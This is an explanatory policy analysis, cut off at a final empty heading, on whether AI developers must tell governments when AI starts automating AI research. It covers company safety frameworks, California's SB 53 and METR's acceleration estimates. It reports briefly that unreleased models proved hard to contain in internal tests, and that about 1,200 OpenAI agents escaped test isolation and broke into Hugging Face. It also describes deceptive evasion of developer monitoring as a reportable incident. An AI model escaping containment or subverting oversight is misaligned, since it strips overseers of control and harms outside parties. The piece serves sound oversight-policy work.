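# Telling Governments When AI Begins to Automate AI Research

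## What would the government be told, and why does it matter?

Automated AI research, which companies often call automated AI R&D, is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI, from writing code and choosing experiments to training the next model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that published policy proposals on the subject in 2026, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could do all of this work by 2028. Company promises, laws in California, New York and the European Union, and bills in the US Congress all bear on whether a developer would have to tell a government that this automation had begun.

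A company can hand most of its research to AI without any visible event, such as a product release or an accident. A government would learn from a report how fast a private company is improving its models, and how much of that speed comes from the models themselves.

### The steps of the work

AI research at a large developer runs in a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a more efficient way to train a model. Someone turns the idea into code, and the team tries it on a small scale first, because a full training run can take three months or more. Someone reads the results and decides what to try next. The company uses the ideas that work to train its next large model, then tests and corrects that model before the cycle starts again.

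AI's first role in this cycle was writing code. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include academics and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe staff at leading companies who now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some who delegate all their coding. Choosing which experiments are worth the computing time, a skill researchers call research taste, has been harder to delegate. IFP saw signs of fast improvement there too, though the evidence was weaker than for coding.

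Once a new model works, the company can use it to help develop its successor almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. In the most extreme case, a model would design and develop its successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and says the company is "not there yet". Some other developers use the same phrase for any contribution by AI to the next model, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), so the phrase is a poor trigger for a legal duty.

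### Why it starts out of sight

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public. Automated research begins there because the company has the model first and knows its own workflows better than any outsider. The work is also digital, with clear measures of success, and a faster research team gives the company a large advantage over competitors.

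A company can start using a new model for research very soon after finishing it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

Release may come much later or never. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer think the companies can safely release them. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment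 only, and some want training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills could not publish the tests. But the companies themselves have shown some of what these models can do. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the most capable models stay inside the companies, public release, when outsiders usually get to examine a model, is no longer a useful time for a government to start paying attention.

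Public test scores don't help much either. IFP noted that as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers an explanation. Someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that reading no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are included. An official who followed only the public scores through the summer could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

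### How far it has gone

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

"Led" here covers tasks that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement.

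*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It graded more than 90% of the work at "AI collaborates" or higher.

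These figures call for caution because Claude graded its own share of the work, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to have embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because a small change can push many tasks over a threshold if they were just below it.

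The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how fast research is progressing. AI could do a quarter of a company's tasks without speeding up progress if the remaining tasks were the slow ones. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR accepts no payment for this work, though the companies supply it with access and computing credit.

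METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to a summary of the findings by the website Globaia, most of that comes from AI helping human researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

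A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in the working day of a researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

- A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows as before, the methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
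- Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must rise by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure up again, to perhaps 10 times.

This is a simple model with assumed weights, and Cotra says the answer could be substantially higher or lower. But its result is close to the informal estimate of Anthropic's staff, who put their speed-up from internal models at about 12 times.

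METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by 15 July, while agreeing that catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low. On 2 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for doubled progress, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

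Other developers have published less. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated "researcher" by March 2028. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement includes a number that a government could track from month to month.

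### From a speed-up to a destabilizing lead

A destabilizing lead is an advantage in AI capability large enough, or growing fast enough, to upset the balance of power between companies or between states. A speed-up could produce one. Suppose two developers improve their models at the same pace, with one six months ahead, and then the leader's pace doubles. Six months later, the leader has made twelve months' worth of progress at the old rate and the rival six, so the gap has grown from six months' worth to twelve.

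By then the rival has reached the point at which the leader sped up. If the rival also doubles its pace, the gap stops growing at twice its original size, even though the rival still reaches each point only six months after the leader. If the rival never speeds up, the gap reaches eighteen months of progress at the original pace one year after the leader's speed-up, and it keeps widening. If the leader's better models raise its pace a second time, the gap is larger in both cases.

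That second rise is uncertain. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which builds better AI. They also list factors that could slow the loop, including diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and the time training runs take.

A lead in automated research is a worry even if no model escapes control or is stolen, the dangers that much of the writing on the subject concerns. Chan and colleagues treat it separately from loss of control. They argue that governments, firms and the separate arms of a state keep one another in check, but that those checks fail once one party is far better than the rest at planning and carrying out its plans. An obedient model would not restore the checks, because it gives the whole advantage to whoever instructs it. Good security may even prolong the lead,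 since rivals catch up partly through theft and leaks.

The authors give a military example of the risk between states. A government might turn a modest lead in research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A rival that feared this would have a reason to threaten or attack first, even if the lead never became decisive. Within one country, IFP worries that a gap between the models a company uses internally and the models everyone else can get could concentrate economic power in the company, or give it an edge in hacking or mass persuasion.

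IFP calls these risks speculative, which seems fair. The evidence that AI has sped up research at one company is now reasonably good, but the claim that this could lead to a decisive advantage rests on argument rather than measurement. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general. Laboratory experiments and supply chains take time, however capable the AI planning them, and capabilities may spread to rivals quickly enough to keep the balance of power. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive, but weaker reasons to keep a government uninformed, because it couldn't tell whether any of them held without knowing the pace of research inside the leading company.

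One proposed use of the information is pacing, which means limiting the speed of automated AI research once it passes an agreed danger point. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

### Three kinds of report

Rules about telling a government differ most in what sets off the duty to report.

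A developer owes a threshold notice when it reaches a capability level that a company or law has named in advance, even if nothing has gone wrong. An automation threshold is a level that concerns automated AI research or the speed-up it causes. Many such levels appear in safety frameworks, in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A letter telling a regulator "our rate of progress has doubled" would be a threshold notice. Anthropic made a similar statement on 10 November, but in a share prospectus.

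A periodic report is due at fixed intervals. If Anthropic had been required to give a regulator a quarterly figure for the share of research that Claude leads, the regulator would have seen that share rise from about 1% to 26% over the spring and summer. If a change came just after one report, the regulator would not learn of it until the next.

An incident report follows a harmful or dangerous event. For example, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking hacking tests in isolation from one another got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident report would not cover a research team getting twice as much done as it did last year, because that is not a harmful or dangerous event.

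SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, calls internal deployment "internal use". Reports under the law go to Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a catastrophic risk, in short, as a risk that a single incident of certain listed kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's body for testing and studying advanced AI.

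### The hypothetical case

We can compare the regimes using one case. On day 0, a large US developer finds that an unreleased model it uses internally has doubled the developer's rate of AI progress. No accident or theft has occurred.

Day 0 is the day of the finding. The doubling may have begun earlier, and Anthropic has told investors that it has in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. Unlike Anthropic in November, the developer in this case has observed the doubling in a model it already has, and it is not selling shares, so it has no prospectus in which to mention the doubling. Whom must the developer tell, what must it tell them, and by what day?

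## What have AI companies promised to tell governments?

The developer in the hypothetical case would probably check its own safety framework first. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, but a company can still rewrite its own. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have all published an automation threshold of some kind. Firm promises to tell a government when a threshold is crossed are much rarer. Anthropic made one but had dropped it by July 2026.

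### Anthropic's two tests

The most detailed threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The threshold is part of a wider category covering AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large expert teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only for AI research. It considers this the easiest field to assess and thinks current models are probably well suited to it. It also expects that faster AI research could very quickly lead to all the other dangers in the policy.

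Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways. One is the substitution test, which requires its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times the cost of the staff.

The acceleration test has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has actually seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
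2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The words "expect" and "plausible" make the test easier to meet, because Anthropic can act on a forecast and doesn't need to prove the cause. The third condition makes it harder. Anthropic decided in July that the test would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors kept the overall pace constant or even reduced it, since the trend might then continue without accelerating. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

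That is a reasonable choice for a company looking for a runaway process, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know whether people or AI are doing the research. A developer could hand most of its research to AI without meeting either test, as long as the pace of research did not double and a few essential jobs still needed people.

### Why double means 81-fold

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods let it get 3 times as much out of each unit. Together, these have the same effect as using 9 times as much computing power with the old methods, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold "effective scaleup".

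Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ninefold growth into one. Growth compounds, so effective computing power increases by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. In this example, its doubling time falls from about 3.8 months to about 1.9 months at the threshold.

The same figures show how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, the methods would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year (81 ÷ 3 = 27). At the usual 3-fold a year, that would take three years. So the methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast, which is the upper end of the range Cotra used. Anthropic warns that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

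The 9-fold baseline is only an example. The company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, a rate it can no longer observe. Two careful analysts could choose different baselines and disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" of any model that needed stronger safeguards than AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Each ASL is a set of safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline for all Anthropic models, and the stricter ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing a model.

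At that time Anthropic had two automation thresholds. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic would then have to apply ASL-3 security. A model would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress, which would require at least ASL-4 security, designed to withstand theft by states. Both thresholds required security above ASL-2, so crossing either would have obliged Anthropic to tell the US government.

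The duty could also apply before Anthropic was sure that a model had crossed a threshold. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it promised to act as though the model had crossed it, which meant moving to ASL-3. In another footnote, Anthropic said that for models it kept from the public, it would "likely" share details of its evaluations with a US government entity instead of publishing them. The hypothetical developer's unreleased model fits this case almost exactly.

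Even so, the promise was weak. Anthropic named no agency, set no deadline and did not specify what the notice would contain. The level of protection a model needed triggered the notice, so the notice did not have to mention automated research. That became a practical problem in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Once the strongest models all needed ASL-3 for that reason, an official could have received a notice about each one without learning anything about the pace of research.

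The clause dates from version 2.0, of October 2024, and the changes Anthropic logged for versions 2.1 and 2.2 concern other matters. It is absent from version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the latest version on 2 December. Section 4 of that version, on governance, commits Anthropic to briefing the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps oversee the company), sharing full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and protecting staff who report violations, but not to notifying a government. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention removing such a commitment, so the clause probably disappeared in version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026.

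The same rewrite removed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. On 10 February, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Version 3.1 clarified in April that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

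So Anthropic dropped the lower threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. By then the company had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for all its strongest new models, which covered part of the same concern without requiring a finding that any threshold had been crossed. But a notice triggered when AI matched an entry-level researcher would have reached a government well before research had doubled in speed. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding consequences.

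### What Anthropic would do now

If the hypothetical developer followed version 3.4, its main duty would be to publish an analysis. Anthropic promises to do this within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose risks from automated R&D, and that these risks significantly exceed those of every model it has already publicly analysed. A model that had doubled the company's pace would very likely qualify, so the analysis should appear by day 30.

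Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities on a date up to 30 days earlier. It must cover any internal model whose risks go significantly beyond those in a previous report, and it must always cover any model that is doing fully autonomous research on a large scale. Anthropic can redact trade secrets and other sensitive details, but must disclose that it has done so. If a report covers a model above the automation threshold and is heavily redacted, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version.

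A government would learn of the doubling from these documents on the same day as everyone else, including rival companies and other states. For some purposes that is an advantage, because no official can keep the news secret. But the company will leave out anything it can't safely tell a competitor, which often includes the details an official would need to judge the size of the lead. Version 2.2 had at least provided for a separate channel to the US government.

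Another gap is that the 30-day clock starts with a finding about a particular model in internal use. The hypothetical developer has made such a finding, but Anthropic's determination of 10 November was more general, and it is not clear that it started the clock.

In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though Anthropic may end it earlier if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The reasoning is that a company far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Yet Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether the promise applies. Each developer can see only its own figures, but a government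 that received comparable notices from several developers could see who was ahead.

### OpenAI's higher bar

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or progress of a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

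The two companies would therefore classify the hypothetical case differently. Doubling the pace of progress halves the time between generations, which meets Anthropic's acceleration test but falls far short of the fivefold speed-up at OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI would probably classify it as High, because doubling progress takes much more than a doubling of the researchers' effective labour. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and a halt to further development at Critical until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

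OpenAI promised in that framework to publish its results for major deployments. This helps little with a model that stays inside the company, since there may be no deployment to report on.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which treats self-improvement as a form of loss of control and ties outside reporting mainly to the company's legal duties. If the danger is loss of control, an obedient model that doubles the pace of research may not look dangerous, although it could give OpenAI a destabilizing lead. And if OpenAI reports only what the law requires, the framework adds little for a government, and whether anyone outside the company hears of the doubling depends on the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

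### How far does "aim to" bind Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Two of them concern automated AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

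Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its policy, that "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". This might include relevant model features, evaluation results and the company's plans for reducing the risk. The clause is closer to a threshold notice than anything in Anthropic's current policy, because it ties informing a government to a named capability level.

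However, the company would have several ways to avoid sending the message. Besides reaching the level, the model must pose a material and unmitigated risk to overall public safety, and sharing must help the development of safe AI. Even then, Google DeepMind would only "aim to" share, so managers could consider telling a government, decide against it, and still argue that they had kept to the framework. The framework also sets no deadline that an outsider could show they had missed.

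In the hypothetical case, a doubled pace would probably count as "substantially" faster. But if the model was well secured, followed instructions and had caused no accident, Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that it had mitigated the risk, and nobody outside the company would hear of it. The clause fits a model that might hurt the public much better than one whose main effect is to put its owner far ahead.

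### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for automating AI research. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and it also set no such threshold. xAI did say it might notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event, but a doubled rate of AI progress would not trigger that kind of incident report.

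Microsoft and Amazon both published thresholds in February 2025. Microsoft's framework covers "advanced autonomy", which includes the ability to carry out AI research and development at an expert level. Amazon's threshold is higher and covers AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Crossing either threshold mainly triggers safeguards and limits on deployment. A developer that kept its model for internal use could double its pace of research without having any obligation to a government under either framework, and it might not even have crossed Amazon's threshold.

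### The first declaration

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that has declared that it crossed an automation threshold. Its reports from the nine months before that declaration show how it reached that conclusion and how much an outsider could have known.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument with access to private material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR published two versions of the review on 8 May, one of the report as METR first received it and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside criticism apparently had some effect, though more than two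 months after the report's date.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered both Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. This is good evidence for regular reports, because anyone who waited for a product launch would not have known that the model existed.

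The August report was less clear about automated research. Anthropic judged that its pace had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Zinner, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI. METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. It thought the public version understated the acceleration.

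The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold, and they may have been right. But a government official told only that the figure was "less than 2" might wait six months before looking again, while one told it was 1.97 would have reason to call the company that afternoon.

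By 6 November, Cotra had concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company declared this itself on 10 November, almost four months after 15 July, the earliest date on which METR had found a crossing plausible. Part of that delay reflects good-faith disagreement about evidence that is hard to interpret, and no notification rule would remove the delay entirely.

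Anthropic made the declaration in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic therefore informed a federal agency, but only in a narrow sense. The SEC's job is to see that investors get the information they need, and it has no particular role in judging the dangers of AI. The cover also carries the usual warning that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

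Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, worth about $58 billion to $64 billion. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, but the company faces no similar penalty for leaving a government out of a voluntary safety policy. That probably helps explain why the clearest statement so far about automated research came in a share offering.

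Zinner looked for a separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models on which the determination partly rested, or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when. It wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not share them because of the company's redactions. Anthropic may have briefed CAISI or another agency in private, though its published policy did not require it to.

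### The Astra precedent

The nearest precedent at another company involves hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It then paused training.

OpenAI spoke up while it was still uncertain, and it changed what it was doing because of the finding. Both steps would be valuable in a notice about automated research, because officials who have to wait for certainty will usually hear too late, and a pause gives them some time to respond.

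There are two reasons not to expect the same with automation. First, testers can check whether a model can hack by giving it a protected computer system to break into, but a doubled rate of progress is a property of the whole company, and the evidence for it accumulates over months as new models appear. Second, a model that can hack almost anything is an immediate liability to its owner, whereas every developer is trying to build a model that doubles the pace of research, so the hypothetical developer would have to report its greatest commercial success as a danger.

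### Why the wording is so loose

The companies' main argument is about competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It gave up that approach in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

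Anthropic's other reason is that nobody yet knows how to write precise rules. It says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. The history of its automation threshold supports this, since the company introduced the threshold in October 2024 and had reworked it four times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the February rewrite, adds that the policy was never as binding as many people believed, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

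Critics reply that people relied on the earlier promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the abandoned commitments, and raises the question of how much Anthropic benefited from the trust such promises had earned. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

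Anthropic's record since then doesn't fully support either side. It narrowed its threshold a week before the date its August report covered, the sort of change Mowshowitz worries about. But it then declared the narrower threshold crossed in November based on expectations, when it could have waited for firmer evidence from its existing models.

Competition is a good reason not to promise a pause, but a much weaker reason not to promise to notify governments. A developer that stops training while its rivals continue loses ground every week, whereas one that sends a confidential letter to an agency can keep working the same day. Officials might leak the letter or intervene because of it, and a company that reports alone may attract attention that its rivals escape. These risks are reasons to choose the recipient carefully and to put every developer under the same duty to report.

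The difficulty of measurement also matters less for a notice than for a pause. A company needs strong evidence before it halts work worth billions of dollars, but it can tell an official "we think the factor is 1.97, and we are unsure." An early notice that turned out to be wrong would do little harm.

Anthropic may have decided that the law would take over this job. It says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and Dario Amodei has since called for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for that legislation and describes the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. Anthropic also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must explain their risks and whether the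 explanations are good enough.

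## What does California's SB 53 require?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made California the first US state with a law written specifically for the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, Cal OES can learn about a model used only inside the company from either the developer's regular summaries of its risk assessments or a report of a serious incident. The developer in the hypothetical case would not have to file an incident report. It would have to mention the doubling in a summary only if it had assessed the doubling as a catastrophic risk, and the law's definition of that term makes it easy to avoid that assessment.

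### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on frontier developers and additional duties on large ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework and send summaries about internal use, and the state can fine only large ones.

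The revenue test suits companies that sell access to their models. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its best model only to build a better one could exceed the computing threshold with almost no revenue. Unless it had a parent company with enough revenue to meet the test, it would not have to submit summaries, even though all its use would be internal.

The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and it took public comments until 1 June 2026. It can only recommend changes. Its review covers who must comply but not what they must report.

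A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must follow its framework, but it decides the content and doesn't have to include an automation threshold. The law also requires a transparency report for each new model a developer deploys. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, so an unreleased model doesn't trigger a report.

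### The full definition of catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm on one of two scales: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damaged or lost. The way the developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model must contribute materially to that harm. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

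- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The developer need not count risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It can also leave out lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Property includes intangible property such as data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

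### The regular summary

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing.

The word "any" gives the developer a lot of discretion. The law doesn't list questions that an assessment must answer, require any measurements or set a minimum length for the summary. A company that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might be breaking its own framework. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn more generally that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the assessment has no minimum requirements, companies have a reason to do fewer assessments or less rigorous ones.

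The law also doesn't define "internal use". Using a model to write code for the next training run surely counts, but it is less clear whether testing an unfinished model for safety does.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but doubts that the summaries will be useful. It notes that companies must file them even when nothing has changed, and warns that they could become a formality unless Cal OES analyses the information and shares it. That seems right, though summaries that report no change would have some value as a baseline, since they might help an official notice when a later one was different.

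### The incident report

A developer must also report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
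4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must tell Cal OES within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES.

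The report can be very short. Cal OES must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description of it, and whether it was associated with internal use. The developer can add to the report later if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is hurt. Amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators days before the final votes, lists this change among several late concessions to the bill's opponents. Arnold and Llerena call this an exceptionally high bar for a report that takes so little effort, and note that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

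### A doubled pace under the statute

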